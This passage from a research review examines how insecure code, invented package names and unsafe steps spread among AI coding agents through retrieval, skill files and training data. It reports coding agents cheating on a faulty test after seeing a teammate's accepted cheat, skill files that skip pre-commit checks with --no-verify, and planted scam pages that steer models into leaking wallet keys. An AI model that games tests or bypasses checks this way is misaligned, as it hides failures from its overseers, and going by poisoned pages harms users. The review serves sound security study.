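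*CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) found an even stronger effect in 85 Java and C tasks when a flawed example was always in the context. CodeLlama 13B produced the tested weakness in 25 of 85 outputs with sound examples, and in 77 or 79 with flawed ones, depending on the version of the test. Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 each produced it in 68 with flawed examples. Adding security advice to the context lowered the counts to 60 for CodeLlama, 51 for DeepSeek and 34 for Qwen, so advice again helped but did not eliminate the example's influence.

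A language model again judged the outputs, and these counts depend on which model is used. When Gadey and colleagues had a second model assess Qwen's outputs, it judged all 85 vulnerable. The tests also used small open models and requests that closely matched the flawed examples. For 50 other requests, a flawed example entered the context only eight times, and six of the eight resulting outputs were vulnerable.

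Saved preferences are another part of the context that can affect security. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) examines preferences for insecure methods in the long-term memories of ChatGPT and Gemini. In one case, such a preference suppressed Gemini's warning about vulnerable code.

### A result that points the other way

*SoK* (2025), a survey of security in AI programming tools that also includes experiments, concludes that models don't learn vulnerabilities from their context. Six models were given 200 short functions in either their vulnerable or their repaired form. Models given the vulnerable form reproduced flaws 1.0% to 5.5% more often, but the differences were not statistically significant. Repaired code didn't help, and different instructions, including one to imitate the pattern exactly, gave similar results.

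The evidence for this conclusion is less clear than it sounds. On average, 47.8 flaws per model appeared with the vulnerable form but not with the repaired one. The paper's description is rather unclear, but the count in the other direction seems to be 31.2. The paper calls this symmetrical, but the first count is about 1.5 times the second, which suggests some copying and is hard to reconcile with an increase of at most 5.5%.

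If the result is right, it might differ from the other studies because agents search for code to use as a template, and so copy more than models that give a single reply. That can't fully explain the difference, since the retrieval experiments also used single replies and found large effects. However, their models were mostly smaller, and their examples often matched the task closely. The safest reading is that a vulnerable function in the context does little harm in some circumstances and a great deal when it looks like a ready solution.

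### Carrying conduct over to a new task

Vaid provides some evidence on whether agents carry copied behavior over to a new task, although the experiments concern cheating, not insecure code. Agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so honest code always failed it, and the instructions forbade tricks to pass it. In the main experiments, which used one OpenAI model, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents then received a new problem with no teammates' work to look at. Within the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on the new problem, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In separate networks of 256 agents, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on their second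 problem. The cheating thus carried over mainly while the earlier conversation remained in the context. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also found that cheating can pass between coding agents, even from small open models to stronger commercial ones. Insecure habits might carry over less readily, because an insecure query usually doesn't help an agent pass a test as a cheat does.

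### Would a web tutorial have the same effect?

The main objection to applying these findings to tutorials is that code in a repository has an authority that a stranger's tutorial lacks. The code belongs to the project, and somebody has presumably accepted it.

There is some support for this. Agents copied more when the prompt told them to follow the project's style. Vaid found that agents' copying of a teammate's cheat fell from 96% to 68% when the record of the teammate's work showed that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. Approval therefore matters, but it can't be the only reason for copying, since 68% is still a large majority. In another of these experiments, agents working alone cheated in 12 of 60 cases after seeing a cheat with no author named, compared with 4 of 60 without seeing it. Presenting the same cheat as a teammate's accepted work made no further difference.

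The retrieval studies also weaken the objection, because the examples in their stores came from other projects. But the system selected those examples and gave them to the model as help with the task, rather than leaving the model to find them on an open website. Supplying them this way is a kind of endorsement.

*The Long Con on the Web* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment with web pages. It tested whether coding agents doing office tasks, such as handling travel expenses, would follow misleading help pages. On a simulated web, each site gave correct help before it recommended an unsafe step. Three agents took that step in an average of 71.4% of 56 scenarios, with up to two attempts at each. An unfamiliar website can therefore gain enough authority to change what an agent does. But the experiment measured unsafe actions in business systems, not the security of code,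 and Xu and colleagues wrote their pages to persuade, unlike the author of a careless tutorial.

Other studies show that web search can make models' outputs less safe or safer. In *SafeSearch* (2025), an agent became more inclined to accept risky medical treatments after reading search results, often because it had found unreliable pages. In *Scam2Prompt* (2025), letting models search the web and check the addresses in their code reduced the share of outputs with malicious addresses from 50.04% to 29.41%.

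None of these experiments gave agents a secure or an insecure version of the same tutorial and then attacked the code they wrote. Sun and colleagues couldn't test this because their agents had no network access. The agents might well have used network access if they'd had it, since GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch the project's original source code in half of its C and C++ runs.

Researchers could run the missing experiment fairly simply by placing the same two versions of a page in the repository's documentation for some agents and in web search results for others. If the documentation's authority explains most of the copying, the insecure version should do much less harm when it comes from the web. If the page's close match to the task matters more, its location should make little difference. An agent is likely to search the web when the repository has nothing suitable to copy, as with the thumbnails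 in the shop's customer page. The tutorial it finds may then be the only example it sees.

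## How do skill files pass invented commands and unsafe steps between agents?

Skill files are instructions for agents, which load them as the procedure for a job. A faulty step in one therefore reaches an agent's work more directly than a faulty step in a tutorial written for people. The best-documented case is react-codeshift, an invented package whose run command spread from a single commit to 237 GitHub repositories. Most of that spread came from ordinary forking, and there is little evidence that agents ran the command. There is stronger evidence that agents act on skill files in general, and that corrections to a skill seldom reach its copies.

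### How an agent finds and follows a skill

A skill consists of a SKILL.md file and sometimes scripts, templates or reference documents in the same folder. The shop from the earlier example might keep a file like this, with the name and description in a header:

```markdown
---
name: staff-pages
description: Adds pages to the staff site. Use when a developer asks for a new staff page.
---

1. Follow the layout of orders.py.
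2. Run the project's tests.
3. Save the work with `git commit --no-verify`.
```

An agent loads a skill file in stages, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* When a session starts, the harness puts only the installed skills' headers into the context, at about 100 tokens each. If a request seems to match a skill's description, the agent loads that skill's body, which the format's specification recommends keeping under 500 lines. The agent opens scripts and reference documents only when it needs them.

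This saves space, but it makes the agent pick a skill by its description, before any of the commands are in its context. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), nothing checks that the instructions match the description or stay within it. If no installed skill fits, the user may ask the agent to recommend one, and the agent may invent a name. Yuan and colleagues asked a model to tell real skill names from invented ones, and it did no better than chance.

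Once the agent loads the example, it treats step 3 as an order. The --no-verify option makes git, the program that records changes to the code, skip checks that the project normally runs before each commit. A developer may have added it when one of those checks was broken. The agent will now skip the checks for every staff page it adds.

Skill files also look like documentation, and people tend to review them as documentation. For example, the skill on Claude Marketplaces' *React Modernization* page starts with a list of what changed in each version of React, a library for building web pages, followed by pairs of code samples labelled "before" and "after". Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026) argue in *From Anatomy to Smells* that developers should instead treat skill files as "executable software artifacts".

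A skill can be harmful even if its author means no harm. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) gives the example of a skill that tells an agent to run commands it finds on a web page. The skill's author may trust that page, but whoever edits it controls what the agent runs.

### From one commit to 237 repositories

Eriksen found react-codeshift through a search he describes in *npx Confusion*. In July 2025, he followed the documentation of MikroORM, a database library, and ran "npx mikro-orm-esm", which failed because no package had that name. He then started searching npm's packages for other npx commands that named nonexistent packages. In December he extended the search to GitHub, where react-codeshift appeared in more than 200 repositories.

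The two real tools whose names react-codeshift seems to blend, jscodeshift and react-codemod, belong together. npm's *react-codemod* page describes a collection of scripts that run on jscodeshift and update React code. The invented command resembles a real one in its details as well as its name:

```
npx react-codeshift --transform=react-codeshift/transforms/new-jsx-transform.js ./src
```

The long path in the middle looks like the path to a real rewriting script, so a reader who knows these tools would see little wrong with it.

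Eriksen traced the command to a commit of 17 October 2025 in wshobson/agents, a public collection of skills. The commit added 47 skills across 14 plugins. Eriksen reports that a language model wrote all of them and that there was no sign of human review. At least two, react-modernization and dependency-upgrade, included instructions for agents to run react-codeshift.

About 100 forks kept the react-modernization file at the same path. One user copied it into more than 30 of their repositories, and a handful of people moved it to other folders. Somebody translated it into Japanese, and another copy replaced npx with the equivalent bunx. Eriksen says that all 237 repositories trace back to the October commit, although the groups he gives numbers for add up to only about 130.

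A fork is a complete copy of a repository that GitHub makes at the click of a button. Its owner may never have opened or installed the skill, so the figure of 237 doesn't measure how many people chose to use the instruction. Forking also copies the instruction without any model having to repeat the original mistake. We learn more from the Japanese translation and the switch to bunx, because a person or a model worked on the text without noticing that the package didn't exist.

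On 14 January 2026 Eriksen registered react-codeshift, and the command began to download his empty package instead of failing, though nobody had changed the skill. Because the command doesn't specify a version, the owner of the name could later change what it downloads. Microsoft's *Your agent just scaffolded a project from 2020* (2026) points out that agents often leave the version out when they write such commands themselves.

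### Who downloaded react-codeshift?

npm counted about 74 downloads on the first day and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five. These counts, the commit and the copies on GitHub are what Eriksen observed. That agents made the later downloads is his inference.

He bases his argument on other unused names he has looked at, which get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from mirror sites and security scanners, and none afterwards. The continuing downloads suggest that something was requesting this name in particular, and a command in more than 200 repositories is the obvious explanation. But 12 downloads in five days could come from a few agents, from people who tried the command by hand, or from a scanner that collects package names from repositories and fetches each one. The package was empty, so it recorded nothing about what had launched it.

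The origin of the name is also partly a guess. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, a later article from the same company, Durnas writes that "we can guess" somebody asked an AI to produce the agent instructions. The company, Aikido, sells security products, and the article recommends Aikido's tool for screening npx commands, so the company benefits from the more alarming reading. But anyone can check the commit and its copies, and Eriksen says that nobody was harmed.

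Eriksen also calls the spread shallow, with no high-star projects involved. This can only be true of the copies, because the original repository is popular. Claude Marketplaces, an unofficial directory, later listed the repository with 41,800 stars and its react-modernization skill with 12,700 installs. Many of those installs may have come after somebody corrected the command.

By 7 March, somebody had corrected the false package name, and the skill told agents to run the real jscodeshift. skills.sh's *react-modernization* (2026), a page in a public skill directory, includes an audit from that day by the security company Snyk. It rated the skill a medium risk because agents would run jscodeshift with scripts from public GitHub addresses, and so download and execute other people's code. The scripts may be fine, but the skill still had agents run a stranger's code without checking it first.

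### Why corrections miss the copies

Editing the original skill doesn't change the copies. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) studied the history of skill files on GitHub, using a dataset of 1.6 million distinct skills in 259,596 repositories. Half of all SKILL.md files there are word-for-word copies of another. Seddik excluded forks, so each copy was added to a repository separately. Only 20.9% of copies followed a later edit of their source.

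Seddik contrasts this with an earlier study, which found that 47% to 84% of copied code files adopt security fixes from the original. The comparison is not quite fair, because the skill figure covers all kinds of edits, and people have more reason to adopt a security fix than a change of wording. It is also uncertain where each skill was copied from. Where an installation tool had recorded the source, Seddik's method identified the same repository in only 26.7% of cases. In the rest, it usually credited a large catalogue instead. The 20.9% is therefore approximate, but the true figure would have to be much higher before one could expect a correction to reach most copies.

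Seddik found that people copy whole catalogues of skills into their repositories far more often than single skills, much as the October commit added 47 at once. Few people probably read each file first. Most copies are never copied again, and nearly all copying starts from a few repositories. One skill with web design guidelines reached 972 repositories through 12 generations of copies.

Risky skills don't seem to have an advantage, however. Skills that bundle programs, approve tools in advance or call for risky actions reached 28.6% of repositories, compared with the 41.1% Seddik would expect if risk made no difference. Perhaps people avoid such skills, or many of them are too specialised to interest anyone else.

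Exact copies of a skill are easier to find than altered ones. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo et al., 2026) describes a detector that compares the header, the prose and the code of two skills separately. Of the 137,470 skills it was run on, 66.8% were closely related to at least one other, and 95.3% of the related pairs had different authors. A search for identical files would have found 20,016 redundant skills, while the detector found 81,427. In one pair, the second author had moved all 26 code blocks of a security-testing skill into separate files but left the first author's name in the header.

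An invented package name is easy to trace through such changes because it stays the same even in a Japanese translation, but an unsafe procedure has no fixed string to search for. Zhu and colleagues started from 938 skills with security-relevant code and found 6,376 related skills, 2,676 of which contained the same pattern. Somebody would have to inspect the rest individually. The detector also can't show who copied from whom, and two people who asked the same model for the same skill might get files that look like copies.

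### Unsafe steps in 138,133 skill files

Zhang and colleagues ran 31 automatic checks on each of 138,133 distinct skill files from 20,556 public repositories and found at least one defect in 91.8% of them. That figure is a poor measure of safety because it includes cosmetic faults, such as repeating the skill's name as a heading (44.3% of files). No study here counts invented packages across skill files.

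Six of the checks concern safety. They search the text for passwords and keys, options such as --no-verify, commands that delete files without confirmation, commands that hide errors, paths that reveal a user's folders, and phrases typical of prompt injection, which is text meant to override the agent's other instructions. The category is somewhat broader than unsafe steps because it also includes leaked information such as passwords.

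At least 14.4% of the files carry an explicit marker of AI generation. The table compares them with the rest.

| | AI-marked (19,857 files) | Unmarked (118,276 files) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one safety defect | 18.9% | 8.2% |
| Tied to one model, platform or operating system | 12.8% | 4.6% |
| Average number of defects | 3.23 | 2.34 |
| No detected defect | 5.0% | 8.8% |

Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that models write worse skills than people. Only some authors and tools disclose AI use, and some platforms add the marker automatically. Careless authors may be more likely to leave in both the marker and defects. The researchers also did not match files with and without the marker for length, platform or popularity. Length could matter a great deal, because files over 500 lines averaged 4.76 defects and files under 50 lines averaged 1.48.

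Other features of the data could bias the comparison in either direction. The unmarked group must contain many model-written files, which would make a real difference look smaller. But a single repository supplied 17,284 files, nearly as many as there are marked files, so one author's template could noticeably change either percentage. Checking only marked files would also miss most of the problems, because unmarked files are so much more numerous that they account for about 72% of all files with a safety defect.

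The checks match text patterns without regard to meaning. If a skill for security reviewers quotes a prompt injection to explain it, a check that searches for the phrase will still flag the skill. Zhang and colleagues found 108 appeals against security warnings on ClawHub, a public skill marketplace, and 63 of those appeals concerned legitimate security skills that mentioned credentials. They tested each check on one artificial file with the defect and one without it, which confirms that the check works as designed but doesn't measure how often it is right about real files. They did not verify the safety findings by hand and advise readers to treat the rates of these findings as upper limits.

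Pattern matching can also miss unsafe instructions written in ordinary words, such as telling an agent to ignore certificate warnings. None of the 31 checks looks up package names, so they would not have caught react-codeshift. *TRUSS* (2026) cites another scan that found a vulnerability in 26.1% of skills, while the safety checks here flagged about 10% of all files. The gap probably reflects different definitions as much as different skills.

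Zhang and colleagues suggest that unsafe steps get into well-meant skills because many people solve a problem in conversation with an agent and then save the result as a skill. This would explain why the files so often contain local paths, installation notes and bypassed checks that made sense on the original computer at the time. The researchers call this a hypothesis and have not compared skills with the conversations that might have produced them. If they are right, the shop's --no-verify is a typical example of a temporary workaround that became standard procedure.

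### What a model could repair

In the same study, Zhang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o-mini could repair 200 defective skills when given a list of the defects and the relevant guidelines. It fixed 58.4% of the defects and introduced about one new defect for every 17 files. It reliably fixed structural faults, but none of the safety bypasses or suspected prompt injections.

The 0% success rate is less informative than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues note that few files in the sample had these defects, and they don't rely on the exact rate. If the sample resembled the whole collection, only about a dozen of the 200 files would have contained a leaked credential, a leaked path or a bypass, and only some of those would have contained a bypass. With ten attempts, a true success rate of about 25% could still produce zero repairs. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, and current models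 might do much better.

Some of these failures may have been correct decisions. If a skill teaches people to recognise prompt injections, a good editor would leave the example in, and the check would still flag it. A bypass is harder to justify, but an editor who sees only the file can't know whether the author needed it. Removing --no-verify from the shop's skill is safe if the broken check has since been fixed, but otherwise the agent will no longer be able to save its work.

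### Faults that survive revision

People who write skill files rarely remove the defects themselves. Hong and colleagues collected advice on how to write skills from 29 online sources and turned it into a list of 26 possible faults, which they call "skill smells". They then checked 238 popular skills and found an average of 10.5 of these faults per file. 69% of the skills had no step for checking the result, 77% had no step for consulting a person, and 67% had nothing to stop the agent from attempting an unsuitable task.

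Of the 238 files, 96 had not changed since their first commit. Hong and colleagues followed the other 142 through 1,199 versions between October 2025 and June 2026. Once all 142 existed, the share of files with each fault hardly changed. The paper's conclusion that faults become more common as skills evolve is doubtful, because the earliest weeks contain very few files and a rise could come from newly added skills rather than old ones getting worse.

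Most of the faults are omissions, like the missing security measures in tutorials. The study therefore shows that authors seldom add safeguards later, but it is weaker evidence that they leave dangerous commands in. Its measurements are also rough, because a language model did most of the detection and its results for some faults differ widely from the researchers' own. The researchers checked a sample of 53 files by hand and found that 36% offered several tools without recommending one, while the model reported this fault in 8% of the 238 files.

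Hong and colleagues did not measure whether the faults affect agents. But it is plausible that the faults persist, because a missing check, like most insecure code, causes no error that would prompt anyone to edit the file.

### Do agents act on what skills contain?

The best evidence that skills change what agents do comes from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark unrelated to security. It tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, natural science and software engineering. The agents attempted each task three times without skills and three times with a set of skills that experts had selected. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

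Three of the agents also worked with skills that the same model had written in an earlier session.

| Agent | No skills | Model-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Zhang and colleagues cite figures from an earlier version of the benchmark, in which curated skills produced a gain of 16.2 points and model-written skills had no measurable benefit. In the revised version, agents with model-written skills did worse than agents with no skills.

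Bad advice explains only part of this drop. Li and colleagues examined 12 runs by Codex and Gemini CLI and found that in 10 of them the agent never opened the model-written skills, so their contents can't have affected the result. Claude Code sometimes used up the time for the task writing the skill. In one run, the agent produced a correct 3D file while preparing its skill but put it in a temporary folder, because it had been instructed not to solve the task yet. The run ended before the agent handed anything in. The figures therefore describe one way of using model-written skills and are a poor measure of their quality.

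In one audited case, a mistake passed from one session to the next through a skill file. The task was to calculate the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The model's skill warned that the coordinates were in millimetres and supplied a script that converted them by a factor of 1,000. In both later runs, the agent ran the script without checking the assumption, and its answer was wrong by that factor. The curated skill contained the opposite warning. Li and colleagues add that somebody later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so the assumption may have been more reasonable than it looked.

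This meets the action test because instructions in a skill file led the agents to run a program. It is better evidence than the react-codeshift downloads, since the researchers could read records of the agents' actions.

SkillsBench also comes close to testing carry-over, because it compares runs with and without skills on tasks that the skills did not specifically cover. Contributors wrote each skill independently of the benchmark, for a class of problems, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to a particular task. One skill explains the statistical method that US government hydrologists use to estimate how often a river will flood. Agents found the right flood-risk stations in 68.5% of runs with this skill, compared with 1.9% without it, when they improvised. Many of the agents with the skill applied the official method correctly to data the skill did not mention.

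A single skill file can therefore carry a procedure into many jobs. The harness supplies the file each time, so the agent doesn't have to remember anything. The react-modernization skill would have produced the same failed command in every project that needed a React upgrade.

The size of the benefit depends on careful selection. Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter for quality, averaging 10.1 out of 12 compared with 6.2 for public skills in general, and they dropped tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) objects to this kind of evidence because agents in ordinary use choose from whatever happens to be installed. Even the curated skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four runs out of 54, which could be chance. But in some of the records, the agent had given up a simpler approach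 for the skill's more elaborate one.

Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with unsafe steps, giving agents a useful skill with and without an option like `--no-verify` and counting how often they use that option in new projects. Agents that follow a skill's statistical method would probably follow its git commands too. They might well recognise and refuse some unsafe steps, though, and a step that bypasses a check is easier to recognise than one that leaves a check out. If an agent does follow a bad step, the code it writes stays in the repository even after the skill is deleted, and other agents may copy it, as they did in the experiments by Sun and colleagues.

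## Do practices return to models through training data and new documents?

Nobody has yet observed the complete loop, in which a model writes a flawed page, an agent copies the flaw into code it publishes, and a later model learns the flaw from that code. Researchers have observed only the separate steps. The best evidence on the training step is *Scam2Prompt*, which found malicious web addresses in 4.24% of the programs that four models wrote. However, criminals had planted those addresses, and the models may have derived some of them from the wording of the requests.

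### Retrieval takes days and training takes months

Suppose the shop's developer publishes customers.py, with its unsafe query, in a public repository. Another agent can find the file through a web search, perhaps within days. If the developer corrects the file, the next agent to open it will read the safe version.

Practices reach models more slowly through training than through retrieval. A company collects text up to a cut-off date, trains a model on it and releases the model some months later. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, and OpenAI released the model in May 2024. Correcting a page after the cut-off does not change a model already trained on it. But one page is a tiny part of the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to train V3, so a practice probably has to appear on many pages before a model learns it, whereas retrieval needs only one page that fits the request.

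### The theft of November 2024

In November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader reported losing about $2,500 after running a script that ChatGPT had written. According to *Scam2Prompt*, ChatGPT first wrote him two scripts for buying a token, and he then asked for one that bought it through pump.fun, a legitimate trading platform. The new script sent his wallet's private key, which gives full control of the money in it, to a fraudulent service. It didn't work at first, so he spent several rounds fixing it with ChatGPT's help. His wallet was emptied within 30 minutes after he ran the final version.

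The attackers had spread documentation for their service across GitHub, Postman, Stack Exchange and Medium, all sites developers use. Pump.fun had no official API for trading, but the fake documentation described that function in almost the same words as the trader's request. GitHub quickly removed a fraudulent repository after the trader reported it, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*, but the service was still running under a slightly different address in August 2025.

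The script contained a false fact, that this address belonged to a genuine trading service, and a dangerous practice, sending a private key to somebody else's server. No legitimate service requires this, because the user's own computer can sign each transaction and send only the signature.

heise online blamed poisoned training data for the theft. An editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* says that ChatGPT had apparently searched the web, because a list of sources is visible in the trader's screenshot. The dates support the second account. The attackers had registered the domain only two months earlier, long after GPT-4o's training data ended. *Scam2Prompt* presents the theft as the reason for studying training data, but it is better evidence of how quickly a planted page can reach a user through retrieval.

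### How the audit worked

*Scam2Prompt* started with two public lists of about 307,000 scam addresses, 28,570 of which still led to readable pages. Three language models read the pages and wrote about 265,000 programming requests based on them. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3 then each wrote programs for these requests without searching the web. The study checked every address in the programs with three detection services and counted an address as malicious if any service flagged it.

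On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. The rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which model wrote the requests and which wrote the code. It stayed similar, at 4.19% to 5.09%, when the models sampled tokens more randomly.

Every request behind the 4.24% figure came from a scam page, and the models that wrote the requests had instructions to steer the answer towards that page. The figure therefore does not measure the risk in ordinary programming. The researchers' slides for *Scam2Prompt* limit it to "sensitive topics frequently exploited by scammers".

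It is also unclear how many of these addresses the models had learnt in training. The sample requests in the slides all name a service, such as HalkBit or Skyroutez. A model that was not trained on any mention of Skyroutez can still guess that its address is the name plus a common ending, and the guess will count as malicious if it matches the scammers' site. Of the 3,150 requests that led all four models to write malicious code, 1,991 themselves mentioned a known scam address or domain.

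All four models produced the same 2,029 malicious domains, but they had only 1,119 full addresses in common. The researchers attribute the shared domains to the public internet, where all the companies collect training data. But guessing would produce a similar pattern, since models given the same service name would often choose the same domain and then make up different endings for the address. Testing the models on scam services set up after their training data ended would help separate the two explanations, because the models could only guess those addresses.

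### Why 12.9% to 47.3% is not an everyday rate

To test newer models, the researchers selected 1,377 of the requests that had led all four original models to write malicious code. People checked that each was something a developer might plausibly ask. Seven models from 2025 then answered them.

| Model | Malicious, share of all requests | Blocked by a content filter | Malicious, share of completed answers |
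|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 37.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek Chat V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 47.9% |

These rates cover only requests that had already led older models to write malicious code. The researchers drew the set from 3,150 requests, 1.2% of the original 265,000. If a model wrote malicious code for 47.3% of those 3,150 and for none of the others, its rate on all the requests would be about 0.6%. The real rate is probably higher, since a new model will also fail on some requests that the older ones handled safely, but this test doesn't measure it. *Scam2Prompt* warns against reading the results as everyday rates.

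For the same reason, the rise from 4.24% to 47.3% doesn't mean that models got worse. The four original models had a rate of 100% on these requests by construction. When the researchers later retested GPT-4o on the set, its rate was 50.04%, higher than any of the seven newer models' rates. The newer models might be modestly better, although the set-ups may have differed.

The researchers also tested whether common safety filters catch the malicious code. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails blocked none of the requests and detected at most 0.7% of any model's malicious programs. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of 3,452 malicious outputs, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. These are general filters for harmful content, and a program that calls a scam service looks much like one that calls a real service.

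Web search helped more, cutting GPT-4o's rate to 29.41%. But the model also had instructions to check every address and refuse if one was unsafe, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from searching. Search probably supplied the address in the 2024 theft, so an agent that searches without checking could well do worse.

These results are only indirect evidence about mistakes in model-written tutorials. Criminals wrote the scam pages to be found and had a reason to repeat the same address across many sites. Nobody is deliberately spreading the mistakes models make in tutorials, though models may make the same mistake on many pages. The audit also counted addresses, which are closer to false facts than to practices.

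Some evidence suggests that training can also pass on insecure patterns. Wu and colleagues found that agents often reproduced a project's code from memory, including its vulnerability. *Scam2Prompt* also cites a 2021 experiment in which researchers planted insecure code in training files, and code-completion models then suggested it in the situations the researchers had chosen. But people wrote or planted the insecure code in both cases, so neither shows a model learning from another model's mistake.

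### When a practice would spread by itself

A simple calculation shows what it would take for a practice to keep spreading through retrieval. It is an illustration, not a forecast:

new documents per document = readers × share who adopt the practice × share who publish the result

If each flawed page leads to more than one other on average, the number of flawed pages grows. If it leads to fewer than one, each round produces fewer pages than the last and the chain dies out.

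Suppose 20 agents read each page, and one in five of those that adopt its practice publishes the result. We can estimate the share that adopt it using the two gaps that Sun and colleagues measured between insecure and secure nearby code. The gap of 35.4 percentage points from the C and C++ projects gives 20 × 0.354 × 0.2, or about 1.4 new pages per existing page. At that rate, the fifth round would add more than five pages. The gap of 7.8 points from the web applications gives about 0.3 new pages per existing page, and all the rounds together would add less than half a page on average.

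Adoption is the only one of the three factors that researchers have measured well, and they measured it in repositories and retrieval systems, not on the open web. If the much smaller effect reported in *SoK* is right, the result would be even lower.

I don't know of any count of how many agents open a typical tutorial. The number of copies of react-codeshift can't be used to estimate this, because most were forks, and forking copies a file even if nobody adopts the practice in it.

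There are figures on how widely AI coding tools are used in public repositories, but not on the share of agents' work that becomes public. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) cites GitHub's figure that more than 1.1 million public repositories adopted AI coding tools between 2024 and 2025. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI and found traces of AI-written code in 17% of proposed changes by mid-2026. That is a minimum, because much AI use leaves no trace. Human review also declined as signs of automation increased, so flaws may now be more likely to be published.

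Practices can also spread much less evenly than an average suggests. In Seddik's study of skill files, most copies were never copied again, while one skill reached 972 repositories. A practice could therefore spread widely from one popular source even if it were rarely copied from anywhere else.

The calculation also leaves out flaws that models produce without copying an example. Suppose models publish 1,000 pages with such flaws each month, and every flawed page leads to an average of 0.3 more. Each month's 1,000 pages would eventually grow to about 1,430, and stopping all copying would prevent only the additional 430, or about 30% of the total.

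### How much of the loop anyone has observed

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, had four small code models write programs, trained each model on 5,000 of its own programs, and repeated this for five rounds. In some versions, a filter chose which programs to train on, using either an external check, such as whether the code compiled, or the model's own judgement of its code. The table shows the share of problems that the models solved on HumanEval+, a standard programming test, with the better-performing filter of each kind.

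| Model | At the start | After five rounds, no filter | With an external check | With the model's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder 1.1B | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama 7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model got much worse when trained repeatedly on its own code, with or without a filter. The paper recommends external checks, but no filter was consistently best across its tests. This setup is close to a worst case, because companies can add human-written code and more thorough tests. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that a code model became less stable when trained repeatedly on generated code. Neither study measured security. The first measured whether programs worked, and *Chasing Shadows* measured how well the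 model predicted text.

A much shorter loop can form within one agent's work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents an ordinary task, such as unpacking an archive, for which the agent could write and save a tool. They then gave the agents a similar task in which security mattered, for example because the archive might contain a malicious file path. Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In about 35% of cases the saved tool was insecure, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly.

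The insecure tools are a small example of a model's own flaw returning to it through a file. But the study didn't compare these agents with agents that wrote new code for the second task, so it doesn't show that saving the tool made the problem worse. The study also relied on another language model to classify which cases were unsafe. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) describes an even shorter loop, in which a model repeatedly revised the same code and often introduced new vulnerabilities, even when asked to make it more secure.

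Studies of public code show that it contains coding patterns produced by models. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) examined commits from the 1,000 top GitHub repositories and more than 7,000 code changes linked to known vulnerabilities. It found nearly identical insecure templates in unrelated projects and attributed them to shared models. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish that the templates return to models, because one model answering similar requests from many developers would produce them even if no earlier copy were in its training data or context.

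Naming style, a harmless example, has changed in a similar way. Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, compared function and variable names in about 1.1 million GitHub repositories. In several programming languages, names became noticeably more uniform from about 2023–2024, when AI coding tools were spreading. *code_transformed* (2025) also reports shifts towards styles typical of model-written code, such as fewer single-letter variable names. Neither study establishes that models caused the change. If they did, it could be because models now write more of the code, because people imitate model-written code, or both.

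None of these studies traces one identifiable flaw through the whole cycle, from a model's output to a public page, then into an agent's published code, and then into a later model that had not produced the flaw before. An invented package name would be the easiest flaw to trace because it can be searched for exactly, but even the names that all five of Churilov's models invented may have come from older human shorthand.

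### The case that errors will die out

So far, newer models' code has been more secure than older models' code in all seven model families that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested. In each of the five open-weight families, the gap between working code and secure code also narrowed significantly. If a strong feedback loop were at work, we would expect security to worsen as training data filled up with older models' code.

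Invented package names fit this case too, since DeepSeek V3.2 invented them far less often in Churilov's test than open models did in 2024. But that is only one open-weight model, and it is far too large for most people to run on their own computers. These improvements also don't rule out a weak loop, since models might have improved faster without one another's mistakes in their training data.

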